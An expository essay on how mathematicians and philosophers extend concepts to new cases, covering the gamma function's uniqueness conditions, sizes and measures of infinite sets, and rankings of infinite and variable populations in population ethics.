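Logarithmic convexity requires f to be at most √(f(x)f(y)) at the midpoint between x and y. Ordinary convexity sets a weaker limit of (f(x) + f(y))/2.

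The Bohr–Mollerup theorem says that Γ is the only positive function on the numbers x > 0 that satisfies three conditions:

- f(1) = 1.
- f(x + 1) = x f(x).
- f is logarithmically convex.

Aycock (2019), in *Euler and the Gamma Function*, gives a proof that traps f between two bounds. From n − 1 to n, log f rises by log(n − 1), because f(n) = (n − 1)f(n − 1). From n to n + 1 it rises by log n. The slope of a convex graph never decreases, so for x between 0 and 1, the average slope from n to n + x must lie between log(n − 1) and log n. Therefore

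(n − 1)^x × (n − 1)! ≤ f(n + x) ≤ n^x × (n − 1)!.

The recurrence turns these bounds into bounds on f(1 + x). For x = ½, they are as follows:

| n | Lower bound on f(1½) | Upper bound on f(1½) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.943 |
| 10 | 0.851 | 0.897 |
| 100 | 0.883 | 0.887 |

As n grows, the ratio of the two bounds approaches 1, so the only possible value is √π/2. The same argument works for every other x. It also uses logarithmic convexity to prove essentially what Euler had assumed, that f(n + x) is close to n^x × (n − 1)! when n is large.

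We can also see directly why a ripple fails, however small it is. The second derivative of log Γ, which measures how strongly its graph bends upwards, is

1/x² + 1/(x + 1)² + 1/(x + 2)² + …

This is always positive, so Γ is logarithmically convex. But it shrinks towards 0 as x grows, while a repeating ripple bends the graph down by the same amount in every unit interval, so eventually the ripple bends the graph down more than log Γ bends it up. With the ripple of 0.01, this has happened by x = 3.25.

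Helmut Wielandt found another condition in 1939, for functions of complex numbers. The function f must have a complex derivative wherever the real part of x is positive, and |f(x)| must stay below some fixed limit where the real part is between 1 and 2. Together with f(1) = 1 and the recurrence, this again leaves only Γ. The rippled functions exceed any such limit because sin 2πx grows exponentially with the imaginary part of x, faster than Γ shrinks.

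Mathematicians disagree about which condition is more natural. Pérez-Marco (2020), in *On the Definition of Euler Gamma Function*, reports that the Bohr–Mollerup theorem became popular with algebraists, while Reinhold Remmert thought Wielandt's condition more natural for complex analysis. Pérez-Marco finds Wielandt's condition satisfactory for Γ, but proposes a third condition because Wielandt's does not carry over to a family of related functions.

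### Hadamard's function

All the candidates so far obey the recurrence, so none of them can have a value at 0. If f(0) were a number, then f(1) = 0 × f(0) would be 0, but f(1) has to be 1. The gamma function also has no value at the negative whole numbers. Near each of these points its values grow without limit.

In 1894 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard gave a function that avoids these gaps:

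H(x) = 1/Γ(1 − x) × d/dx log[Γ((1 − x)/2) / Γ(1 − x/2)].

Where the formula is undefined, we define H as the limit of nearby values. H equals (n − 1)! at every positive whole number n, and it has a value and a complex derivative at every complex number. Davis points out that this makes H a simpler solution than Γ from the point of view of complex analysis.

But H does not obey the recurrence. Instead,

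H(x + 1) = xH(x) + 1/Γ(1 − x).

The extra term is 0 when x is a positive whole number, so the recurrence holds for the factorials themselves but fails between them. For example, H(½) is about 0.886, so the recurrence would make H(1½) half of that, about 0.443, but H(1½) is about 1.007. For (5½)!, Hadamard's function gives 280.3002.

| | Γ(x) | Davis's flat start | Γ(x)(1 + 0.01 sin 2πx) | Hadamard's H(x) |
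|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial values | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Recurrence | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Smooth for x > 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Convex for x > 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Logarithmically convex for x > 0 | yes | no | no | no |
| Has a value at 0 | no | no | no | yes |
| Value at 1.25 | 0.906 | 1 | 0.915 | 1.015 |

All four are extensions in the strict sense. Mathematicians had to choose between a function with no gaps and one that obeys the recurrence, and they chose the one that obeys the recurrence.

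### Did the theorem justify the choice?

By 1922 mathematicians had been using Euler's function for almost two centuries. Carl Friedrich Gauss and Adrien-Marie Legendre had published tables of its values, and Bernhard Riemann had used it to study prime numbers. Davis writes that the theorem took 193 years to discover, though its proof fits on one page.

Others had found conditions that single out Γ before then, but these were less satisfying. In 1856, for example, Karl Weierstrass required that f(x + n)/((n − 1)! × n^x) approach 1 as n grows. Aycock shows that Euler had already reached this condition in a paper published after his death. The condition is a precise version of the approximation behind Euler's product, so someone who doubted that approximation would have no reason to accept it. Davis considers such conditions "hardly 'natural'", because they depend on deeper properties of Γ.

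The theorem cannot be why mathematicians first accepted Γ. They were also looking for conditions that would select the function they already had. Davis describes adding conditions until only one solution is left, and writes that "we will hope that the solution coincides with Euler's". If logarithmic convexity had selected some other function, mathematicians would probably have dropped the condition and kept Γ. For the same reason, the fact that several conditions select Γ is not strong evidence for it.

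Still, the ordinary factorials already have a version of logarithmic convexity, so the condition is more than a description of Γ. To get from one factorial to the next we multiply by 2, then by 3, then by 4. Because this growth factor keeps rising, (n!)² is always less than (n − 1)! × (n + 1)!. For n = 3, 36 is less than 48. Bohr and Mollerup's condition extends this law to the numbers in between, much as the recurrence extends the rule 6! = 6 × 5!. This gives someone who has never seen Euler's integral a reason to choose Γ, though it doesn't show that Hadamard was wrong to want a function without gaps.

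Before 1922, the better justification for Γ was that it worked. In an even number of dimensions n, the volume of a ball of radius 1 is π^(n/2)/(n/2)!, which needs only ordinary factorials. In two dimensions, it gives π, the area of a circle. In one dimension, the "ball" is the line from −1 to 1, which has length 2, and the formula gives this length only if (½)! is √π/2. Hadamard's value, about 1.007, would give 1.76. Euler's value also gives the correct volume in three dimensions, 4π/3. R passes this test too, because the test covers only half-integers, where R's ripple is 0. But Euler's integral also appears throughout mathematics and physics, and R has no comparable record of use.

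Pérez-Marco distinguishes a characterization, which picks out a function we already have, from a definition, from which we develop the whole theory. The Bohr–Mollerup theorem began as a characterization. Emil Artin based a short book on it in 1931, and the French mathematicians who wrote as Nicolas Bourbaki later made it the starting point of their account of Γ. For their readers, logarithmic convexity does justify the choice, because they encounter it before the integral.

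People who extend a value to a new case may also become confident of the answer before they can state a principle that supports it. The history of the factorial suggests that this isn't necessarily a mistake. But if they then look for a principle that gives the answer they already accept, finding one adds little support unless they have another reason to believe the principle. Euler's successors could also check (½)! against the length of a line, and it is much less clear how one could check a value.

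## Size and volume of infinite sets: when the wanted properties conflict

The factorials had too many extensions, and mathematicians needed an extra condition to choose one. They had the opposite problem with the size of a collection, and later with the length of a set of points. On infinite sets, the properties they wanted to keep contradict one another, so no extension has them all.

### Two principles of counting

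Two principles about size hold for all finite collections:

- **The pairing principle:** two collections have the same size exactly when we can pair off their members with none left over.
- **The part–whole principle:** a collection is larger than any part of it that leaves something out.

Two collections are the same size if their members can be paired one to one. A waiter who puts one fork beside each knife knows there are as many forks as knives without counting either. Euclid's *Elements* states the other principle: "The whole is greater than the part."

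The even numbers 0, 2, 4, 6, … leave out some of the counting numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, …, so by the part–whole principle there are fewer even numbers than counting numbers. But we can pair 0 with 0, 1 with 2, 2 with 4, and in general n with 2n. Nothing is left over on either side, so by the pairing principle the two collections have the same size. No notion of size can satisfy both principles here.

Galileo described the same conflict in *Two New Sciences* (1638), using square numbers. His spokesman in the dialogue concludes that "equal", "greater" and "less" apply only to finite quantities, so Galileo in effect declined to extend the concept of size to infinite ones.

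Others were willing to compare infinite collections. Mancosu (2009), in *Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers*, traces the idea back to the ninth-century mathematician Thabit ibn Qurra, who held that the even numbers are half of all numbers because one of every two consecutive numbers is even. Bernard Bolzano, a mathematician and philosopher in Prague, knew that we can pair an infinite collection with a part of itself, but in *Paradoxes of the Infinite* (1851) he denied that this makes the two equal in size. He may have wavered. He had earlier argued that there are infinitely more whole numbers than squares, and in a letter of 1848 he called that argument "completely false". One editor took this to mean that Bolzano had come to accept pairing as proof of equal size, but Mancosu doubts that the change extended to his work on geometry.

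Georg Cantor kept the pairing principle, now often called Cantor's criterion, and weakened the part-whole principle to "a part is never larger than the whole". He granted that the counting numbers have "more reality" than the even numbers, since they also include the odd numbers, but held that the two collections have the same number of members.

Cantor's choice also meant giving up some laws of arithmetic. Adding one member to the counting numbers doesn't change their size, so if c is that size, c + 1 = c + 0. Cancelling c would give 1 = 0, so the cancellation law fails. *The Euclidean numbers* (2017) notes that Cantor's criterion conflicts not only with Euclid's common notion about wholes and parts but also with his notion that equals subtracted from equals leave equals. By Cantor's criterion there are as many even numbers as counting numbers, but taking the even numbers away from the counting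 numbers leaves the odd numbers, while taking all the counting numbers away leaves nothing.

### Numerosities

The simplest way to make the even numbers half of all numbers is to use *density*, the limit of the fraction of the first n numbers that belong to a collection. The even numbers have density ½ and the multiples of 3 have density ⅓. But every finite collection has density 0, so density does not extend size. It also breaks the part–whole principle, because adding the number 1 to the even numbers leaves their density at ½.

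In 1995 the Italian mathematician Vieri Benci proposed a method that does extend finite size and keeps the part–whole principle. He developed it with Mauro Di Nasso and Marco Forti. They count each collection in stages, recording how many members it has up to 0, up to 1, up to 2 and so on:

| Members up to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All counting numbers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
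| Even numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Odd numbers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 3 and 5 only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last row stays at 3, the ordinary size of that collection. The rows for infinite collections keep growing, so we need a way to compare whole rows. The row for the even numbers is lower than the row for all the counting numbers at every stage from 1 onwards, so there are fewer even numbers than counting numbers. But the rows for the even and odd numbers are equal at stages 1, 3, 5, …, and the even row is one higher at stages 0, 2, 4, ….

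To settle such cases, Benci and Di Nasso use an *ultrafilter*, which specifies which sets of stages count as "large". It must meet four conditions:

- Of any set of stages and the set of remaining stages, exactly one is large.
- The stages that two large sets have in common form a large set.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- No finite set is large.

Two collections have the same *numerosity* if their rows agree on a large set of stages. If one collection is part of another and leaves out the number m, its row is lower at every stage from m onwards. Only finitely many stages come before m, so the part always has the smaller numerosity.

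Numerosities also obey the ordinary laws of addition and multiplication, including cancellation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Numerosities* describes their arithmetic as much better behaved than that of Cantor's infinite numbers.

In exchange, we have to make arbitrary choices. If the odd stages form a large set, the even and odd numbers have the same numerosity, so the numerosity of all the counting numbers is even. If the even stages form a large set, the numerosity of the even numbers is one greater than that of the odd numbers, so the total is odd. Both choices satisfy all the conditions. Mancosu recalls that Descartes refused to answer people who asked whether an infinite number is odd or even.

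The theory also needs a special kind of ultrafilter, called selective. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute that one exists.

In a 1981 MIT thesis, Fred Katz collected all the truths about finite collections that we can state in terms of parts and "smaller than", without mentioning pairing. He showed that these truths, including the part–whole principle, can all hold for the collections of counting numbers too. So the old laws conflict only if we include pairing among them. Katz then added the rule that one collection is smaller than another if, as we count up through the numbers, it eventually has fewer members so far and stays behind from then on. By this rule there are fewer squares than multiples of 1,000, but the theory still doesn't settle whether there are as many even numbers as odd numbers.

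### Was Cantor's choice inevitable?

The logician Kurt Gödel argued in 1947 that there was hardly any choice but to accept Cantor's criterion:

1. The number of objects in a collection doesn't change if we change only their properties or relations, such as their colors or positions.
2. If we can pair the members of A with those of B, we could in theory change each member of A until it was just like its partner.
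3. A would then be indistinguishable from B, so A and B must have the same number of members.

Mancosu replies that anyone who accepts step 1 for infinite collections has already accepted Cantor's answer. Numerosities violate step 1 because they depend on how we group the members as we count. If every counting number n turned into 2n, only the even numbers would be left, and the numerosity would fall by about half. Someone who counts with numerosities therefore has no reason to grant Gödel's premise.

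Gödel's argument also works in only one direction. Its conclusion is that two collections have the same size if we can pair their members. To say that there are more real numbers than counting numbers, Cantor needs the converse too, that two collections differ in size if we cannot pair their members. Philosophers still debate whether having the same size consists in having such a pairing. Lanzet (2023) defends Cantor's conception against Whittle's objections.

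Buzaglo thought that Gödel's constraints force a unique extension, but that other constraints "no less natural" lead to different results. Ternullo doubts that Cantor's infinite numbers can be derived with Buzaglo's logic. This doubt is narrower than Mancosu's, because a different logic might succeed. But Ternullo's lecture *Alternative Conceptions of the Infinite* (2022) also includes numerosities among the alternatives to Cantor's approach, some of which are richer.

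In 1984 the philosopher Philip Kitcher defended Cantor differently, arguing that only Cantor's extension was fruitful. He argued that Cantor's numbers obey analogues of the laws of arithmetic, while Bolzano could not even compare two infinite collections unless one contained the other. Numerosities undercut this argument, since they allow such comparisons and obey the ordinary laws more fully. Kitcher also argued that Cantor's theory explained things outside itself. For example, we can list all the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, but not all the real numbers, so most real numbers solve no such equation. Numerosities have some uses in number theory and probability, but none comparable so far. Mancosu accepts that Cantor's theory has been more fruitful, but adds that it may be too early to judge its rival.

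### Parker's criticism of numerosities

Gödel's argument did not persuade Matthew Parker either, but in *Set Size and the Part-Whole Principle* (2013) he argued that any theory that keeps the part–whole principle must be either very weak or largely arbitrary. Let E be {0, 2, 4, …}, O be {1, 3, 5, …}, and F be {2, 4, 6, …}. Adding 1 to every member turns E into O, and doing it again turns O into F. Because the two steps are the same, we would expect each to change the size by the same amount. But E has exactly one more member than F, so each step would have to reduce the size by half a member.

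Benci and Di Nasso suggested tie-breaking conditions for cases like this. One requires the positive multiples of k to make up exactly 1/k of the positive whole numbers. O and F then have the same size, and E is one larger. Parker answers that we could just as reasonably start from 0 and require the multiples of k to make up 1/k of the numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on. Then E and O have the same size, and F is one smaller. Choosing between the two conditions amounts to choosing a preferred starting point on the number line.

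A similar problem affects sets of points. If we mark the points on a circle at angles of 0, 1, 2, 3, … radians from a starting direction, no two of them coincide, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. If we then turn the set by 1 radian, each point moves to where the next one was, so the set loses its first point and, by the part–whole principle, becomes smaller. Turning it by 44 radians removes 44 points, and since 44 radians is seven full turns plus about one degree, a turn of about one degree does the same. On Parker's reading, the part–whole principle conflicts here with another of Euclid's common notions, that things which coincide with one another are equal.

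Parker uses the example of a lunch truck to explain why arbitrary answers do harm. Meal A is free. Meal B is A plus a side dish, for a dollar. Meal C also costs a dollar, but we have no way of comparing it with A or B. Someone who wants a complete ranking might arbitrarily place C above A and level with B, and then pay a dollar for C with no good reason to prefer it to the free meal. Once arbitrary rankings are mixed with justified ones, they are hard to tell apart.

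Cantor's theory also leaves questions open. The standard axioms don't settle the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the counting numbers but smaller than the real numbers. Parker replies that this question is about which pairings exist, and we know what would answer it. But even if we knew every fact about sets, we would still have no rule for deciding whether E and O have the same numerosity.

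We could instead leave the sizes of some sets incomparable. *On the limits of comparing subset sizes within N* (2024) discusses such a theory by Kateřina Trlifajová, which needs no ultrafilter and gives each set a unique size, but doesn't always determine which of two sizes is greater. *Counting Sets with Surnatural Numbers* (2023) reports that Trlifajová's sizes mostly agree with numerosities but differ strikingly for the set of all fractions. So the part–whole principle alone does not determine how to extend size to infinite sets, even for a set as familiar as the fractions.

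### Vitali's proof

The number of points in an interval doesn't determine its length. Multiplying by 2 pairs the points between 0 and 1 with those between 0 and 2, so by Cantor's criterion the two intervals have equally many points, though the second is twice as long.

We know the length of an interval and would like to extend length to every set of real numbers. It seems reasonable to require the following:

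- **Unit length:** the interval from 0 up to, but not including, 1 has length 1.
- **Translation invariance:** sliding a set along the line does not change its length.
- **Countable additivity:** if we split a set into a finite or infinite list of non-overlapping pieces, its length is the sum of their lengths.

A lecture note from MIT OpenCourseWare also states the assumption that a length is never negative, though it may be infinite. In 1905 the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Vitali proved that no notion of length satisfies these requirements for every set of real numbers. The proof goes as follows:

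1. Sort the numbers in the unit interval into families, putting two numbers together if their difference is a fraction. For example, √2 − 1 and √2 − 0.9 belong to the same family.
2. Choose one number from each family, and let V be the set of chosen numbers.
3. For each fraction q between −1 and 1, slide V by q. We can list these fractions, so we can list the copies of V.
4. No two copies overlap. If v + q = w + r, with v and w in V, then v and w differ by a fraction and belong to the same family. We chose only one number from each family, so v = w and q = r.
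5. Together the copies cover the unit interval, because every number x in it differs from the chosen member of its family by a fraction between −1 and 1. All the copies lie between −1 and 2, so their total length is at least 1 and at most 3.
6. By translation invariance, all the copies have the same length L. By countable additivity, their total length is L + L + L + …. This is 0 if L is 0, and infinite if L is positive. It can't be between 1 and 3.

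Step 2 relies on the axiom of choice to choose the numbers, without giving a rule for choosing them. Hamel also needed this axiom to obtain the irregular solutions of Cauchy's equation.

### Cutting up a ball

Vitali's proof needs infinitely many pieces, but in three dimensions the wanted properties conflict even if we require additivity only for finitely many. Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski proved in 1924 that we can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them, using only slides and rotations, into two balls of the original size. Raphael Robinson later showed that five pieces are enough. The textbook *The Banach–Tarski Paradox* describes another version, in which the pieces form a single ball twice as large.

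A ball can be cut into finitely many pieces that can be slid and rotated to form two balls, each the same size as the original. If every piece had a volume that stayed the same when it moved, the volume of one ball would equal the volume of two. So no finitely additive volume that is unchanged by slides and rotations can cover every set in space and also give a ball its usual volume.

The construction uses two rotations, a and b, about different axes. We can choose them so that a string of these rotations and their reversals, such as a, then b, then a reversed, brings everything back to where it started only if it contains a rotation next to its own reversal. If we add a to the end of every string that ends with "a reversed", the last two steps cancel, leaving every string that does not end with a. Together with the strings that do end with a, these make up all the strings. The strings ending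 with b and with "b reversed" give a second complete set in the same way.

To get from strings to points, Banach and Tarski grouped the points of the ball into families, putting two points together when these rotations can carry one to the other. They then used the axiom of choice to pick a starting point from each family, much as Vitali did. Points on the axes of rotation need separate treatment. The resulting pieces are infinitely intricate sets of points that could not be cut from a physical ball. The method doesn't work in the plane, because motions of the plane don't combine as freely as these rotations do.

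### Ways out

Most mathematicians respond by restricting the domain. In Henri Lebesgue's theory, a set's outer length is the smallest total length that can be approached by covering the set with a list of intervals. A set A inside the unit interval has a length, equal to its outer length, exactly when the outer lengths of A and of the rest of the interval add up to 1. For Vitali's set, the two outer lengths add up to more than 1, so it has no length. All the laws hold for the sets that remain, which include every set we can build from intervals in a countable number of steps.

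Banach showed in 1923 that we can instead give every set on the line a length, and every set in the plane an area, if we require additivity only for finitely many pieces. These measures agree with Lebesgue's wherever his are defined, and slides, rotations and reflections don't change them. But we can fit any finite number n of separate copies of Vitali's set V between −1 and 2, so n times its length L is at most 3, and L must be 0. Countably many copies of V, each of length 0, then cover an interval of length 1. Probability theory and much of calculus rely on countable additivity to rule this out.

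Banach's solution extends to three dimensions only if we let some sets change volume when we rotate them. *Query concerning measure* (joeshipman 2006), a post to a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, explains that in any number of dimensions there is a finitely additive measure that assigns a volume to every set and keeps that volume the same when we slide the set. This follows from the Hahn–Banach theorem, which Constantin suspected might bear on extending values.

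We could also give up the axiom of choice. In *A Model of Set-Theory in Which Every Set of Reals is Lebesgue Measurable*, Solovay (1970) built a model of set theory in which Vitali's construction is impossible and every set of real numbers has a length. He had to assume that the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite number, is consistent with the standard axioms. His model keeps a weaker axiom of choice, which is enough for most of calculus, but it has no Hamel basis and none of the ultrafilters that numerosities need. The Hahn–Banach theorem also fails in the model, because it implies that some sets have no length.

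| | Lebesgue | Banach | Slides only | Solovay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every set | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Additive for infinite lists of pieces | yes | no | no | yes |
| Unchanged by rotations | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Works in three dimensions | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Keeps the full axiom of choice | yes | yes | yes | no |

Lebesgue's restriction causes few problems in practice. Surveyors and physicists never need the length of Vitali's set, and mathematicians can usually check that the sets they work with are measurable.

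The designer of an AI system could likewise leave a goal undefined for some states of a new world model. This would avoid the arbitrary rankings that Parker warns about, but it would cause as few problems as Lebesgue's restriction only if the system never had to choose between unranked states. A designer can't assume that, and philosophers who try to add up the welfare of infinitely many people already have trouble with cases they consider important.

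## Total welfare: a value extended to infinite and changing populations

For a fixed, finite group of people, there is a simple way to compare outcomes. We give each person a number for how well their life goes, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and add the numbers up. The outcome with the higher total is better. This ranking obeys at least four laws:

- **Pareto:** if someone is better off and nobody is worse off, the outcome is better.
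- **Anonymity:** if people swap welfare levels, the outcome is equally good.
- **Completeness:** of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Philosophers and economists have tried to extend the ranking to infinite populations and to outcomes with different numbers of people. In both cases, they found that the laws they wanted to keep conflict.

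### Infinitely many people

Bostrom (2011) argues in *Infinite Ethics* that the universe is probably infinite and contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people. If so, the totals of good and bad are both infinite, and nothing we do changes either. A theory that ranks outcomes by their totals would then imply that causing a famine is no worse than ending one. Bostrom calls this problem "infinitarian paralysis".

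We could try to rank infinite outcomes by the laws instead of the totals. Write an outcome as a list of everyone's welfare, and compare

u = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and v = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …).

The second person is better off in v and nobody is worse off, so v is better by Pareto. But v is also a rearrangement of u. The third person's 1 goes to the second person, the fifth person's to the third, the seventh's to the fifth, and so on. The second person's 0 goes to the fourth person, the fourth's to the sixth, and so on. If anonymity covers every rearrangement, u and v are equally good, which contradicts Pareto. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, credits this example to Luc Van Liedekerke. This is another form of the old conflict between pairing and the part–whole principle, because the people with 1 in u are only part of the people with 1 in v, yet we can pair the two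 groups off.

Most authors keep Pareto and weaken anonymity, but Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero weaken Pareto to keep anonymity. Suppose there is exactly one person at each whole-number welfare level, positive, negative or zero. If everyone gains 1, there is still exactly one person at each level. Hamkins and Montero conclude that the outcome is no better. Askell replies that everyone would rather live in the world where they have gained 1, which is a strong reason to think it better.

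The usual weaker law is *finite anonymity*, which covers only rearrangements of finitely many people's welfare. It can't conflict with Pareto, because a finite rearrangement leaves the total for those people unchanged, so if anybody gains, somebody else loses. The two laws together already settle some practical cases. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, imagines that we can save either one person or five others, while infinitely many people live good lives elsewhere:

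- **Save one:** (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, …)
- **Save five:** (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …)

Both totals are infinite. But swapping the first two people's welfare in the first outcome gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, …), which is as good as the original by finite anonymity and worse than saving five by Pareto.

Finite anonymity may be too weak to guarantee impartiality. The economist Luc Lauwers pointed out that it allows a rule that depends only on the level that even-numbered people's welfare approaches in the long run, so that the welfare of odd-numbered people doesn't count. Lauwers proposed that rearranging people within blocks of equal length should also make no difference to how good an outcome is, even if there are infinitely many blocks. This stronger law makes (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) equally good, and is still compatible with Pareto.

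### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that some complete ranking does satisfy both Pareto and finite anonymity. The construction has two steps:

1. Count x as at least as good as y if some finite rearrangement of x gives every person at least as much as y does. This leaves many pairs unranked, including (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …).
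2. Fill in the missing comparisons. A theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 guarantees that we can do this without reversing any comparison from the first step. Its proof uses the axiom of choice.

Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, gives another construction, which uses an ultrafilter, as the theory of numerosities does. We add up the utilities in each outcome one person at a time, and outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if its running total is at least as high at a "large" set of stages. For (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …), the running totals match the counts of even and odd numbers in that theory. Whether the first outcome is better or the two are equally good therefore depends on the same arbitrary choice of which sets of stages are large.

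Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical measure of welfare can satisfy Pareto and finite anonymity together, even if each person's welfare is either 0 or 1. The idea of the proof is as follows:

1. List the fractions between 0 and 1, and assign one to each person.
2. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let S(p) be the outcome in which the people whose fractions are below p have 1 and the rest have 0. Let T(p) be the same outcome with one of the rest raised to 1. By Pareto, T(p) must get a higher number than S(p), so there is a gap between the two numbers.
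3. Take a larger real number q. S(q) has infinitely many more 1s than S(p), while T(p) has only one more. After at most one swap, S(q) is better than T(p) by Pareto. The gap for q therefore lies entirely above the gap for p.
4. The measure would need a separate gap for every real number between 0 and 1. Each gap contains a fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such measure exists.

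Svensson's ranking is possible because a ranking need not come from a measure, but nobody can use it to make a decision. In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) showed that any complete ranking of this kind yields a set with no length, as Vitali's proof did. No such ranking exists in Solovay's model, so the weaker axiom of choice that holds there is not enough to prove that one exists. Zame also showed that no explicit rule can be proved from the standard axioms to give such a ranking. Lauwers reached a similar conclusion by a different method, even for outcomes in which everybody has either 0 or 1. He recalls Hermann Weyl's comparison of this type of proof to an announcement that a treasure exists, without disclosing its location, and adds that in this case nobody will ever disclose it.

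Zame also claimed that rankings with finite anonymity must leave almost all pairs of outcomes tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, show that this is wrong. They adapt Svensson's construction to get a ranking in which two outcomes tie only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other, and which ranks one outcome strictly above the other in almost every pair. Zame's other results stand, so we still have no way of finding out which outcome such a ranking places higher.

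### Overtaking

Economists often use a rule that they can write down, the *overtaking criterion*, which goes back to Carl Christian von Weizsäcker. We add up the welfare in both outcomes in order and compare the running totals. Outcome x is better than y if, from some stage onwards, its running total stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. In symbols,

lim inf ((x₁ − y₁) + (x₂ − y₂) + … + (xₙ − yₙ)) > 0.

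Bostrom uses the example of an immortal person whose welfare on successive days is either 3, 2, 3, 2, … or 4, 0, 4, 0, …. The running totals are 3, 5, 8, 10, 13, … and 4, 4, 8, 8, 12, …. The first life has the higher total from the fourth day on, so it is better.

The criterion satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity, but it is incomplete. For example, it doesn't rank (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because their running totals are equal at every second stage. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, extended Basu and Mitra's theorem to show that no numerical measure preserves the criterion's rankings. Bostrom explains why lacking a numerical measure matters. To choose between a safe option and a gamble, we need to know how much better one outcome is than another, and we can't learn that from a ranking alone.

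A more serious problem is that the verdict can depend on the order in which we count people, even though the order doesn't affect anyone's welfare. Suppose there are infinitely many Reds and infinitely many Blues. In outcome A every Red has welfare 1 and every Blue has 0, and in outcome B it is the reverse. A overtakes B if we repeatedly count two Reds and then one Blue, but B overtakes A if we repeatedly count two Blues and then one Red.

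People don't have a natural order as days do, but we could count them by time or place. Bostrom illustrates a problem with this using a hotel that has infinitely many rooms. In one outcome, two out of every three rooms have a happy guest, and in the other, only one in three does. Counted room by room, the first outcome is better, but the guests can turn either outcome into the other just by swapping rooms. By this count, the world then becomes better or worse even though nobody's life does. Bostrom thinks this conflicts with classical utilitarianism, but allows that accepting it might be a fairly small concession.

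### People or places

Wilkinson makes that concession and applies Pareto to positions in space and time. To compare two outcomes, we add up the welfare in each inside a growing sphere around some point. Wilkinson counts one outcome as better if its total eventually stays higher wherever we put the centre.

Askell holds that Pareto should apply to people. A case from James Cain illustrates the disagreement. Everyone in an infinite world starts out happy, but a sphere of suffering grows forever and eventually reaches each of them. At any time only finitely many people are suffering, so if we add up the welfare at each time, the world seems very good. Yet every person is happy for a finite time and then suffers forever.

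Keeping Pareto for people leads to a problem of its own. Askell assumes that a ranking depends only on what the outcomes are like, and not on which particular people live which lives. Return to the Reds and Blues. Let C and D be outcomes exactly like A and B, except that all the Blues and half of the Reds now live the lives that the Reds lived before, and the other half of the Reds live the lives that the Blues lived. A version of Askell's argument then goes as follows:

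1. C is better than B by Pareto. The Blues have 1 in both, and half of the Reds have 1 in C instead of 0.
2. A is better than D by Pareto. The Blues have 0 in both, and half of the Reds have 0 in D instead of 1.
3. Suppose that B is at least as good as A. C and D differ from A and B only in who lives which life, so D is at least as good as C.
4. Then D is at least as good as C, which is better than B, which is at least as good as A, which is better than D. By transitivity, D is better than itself, which is impossible.

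So B is not at least as good as A. If we exchange the Reds and Blues, the same argument shows that A is not at least as good as B either. The two outcomes are therefore incomparable, and Askell concludes that most pairs of infinite worlds are also incomparable.

Wilkinson considers this unacceptable. Suppose that infinitely many people stand in a line, and we must let either every second person or every fifth person die. A similar argument implies that the two outcomes are incomparable, though letting every second person die seems clearly worse. Wilkinson accepts incomparability between exotic worlds, but not between the outcomes of choices people actually face.

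In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Askell warned that rejecting Pareto could also affect which principles we accept in finite cases. Wilkinson's proposal partly answers this worry because it satisfies Pareto for people whenever only finitely many of them are in different places in the two outcomes. But its spheres rely on a simple notion of distance that relativity does not support, a problem Wilkinson takes up in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*. *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell, 2024) shows that, when chance is involved, Pareto for people also conflicts with the principle that an option is better if it is sure to turn out better.

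### Changing numbers of people

Even with finite populations, we need to extend the ranking if our choices affect how many people will exist. On the *total view*, the outcome with the higher total is still better. On the *average view*, the outcome with the higher average is better. Suppose ten people have a welfare of 100, and we can add some others without affecting them:

| Outcome | People | Total | Average |
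|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Add one person at −10 | 11 | 990 | 90 |
| Add ten people at 50 | 20 | 1,500 | 75 |

On the average view, adding one person whose life is worse than nothing can be better than adding ten people with good lives. Adding miserable people can even be an improvement. If the original ten people each had a welfare of −100, adding ten more at −50 would raise the average to −75.

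Both views extend the original ranking. When two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one with the higher total also has the higher average, so we cannot choose between the views by looking at cases with a fixed population.

The total view avoids these verdicts but implies another that many people find hard to accept. Ten billion people at 100 have a total of 1 trillion. Two trillion people at 1, with lives barely worth living, have a total of 2 trillion, so on the total view the second population would be better. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit used the name *repugnant conclusion* for the general claim that, for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better.

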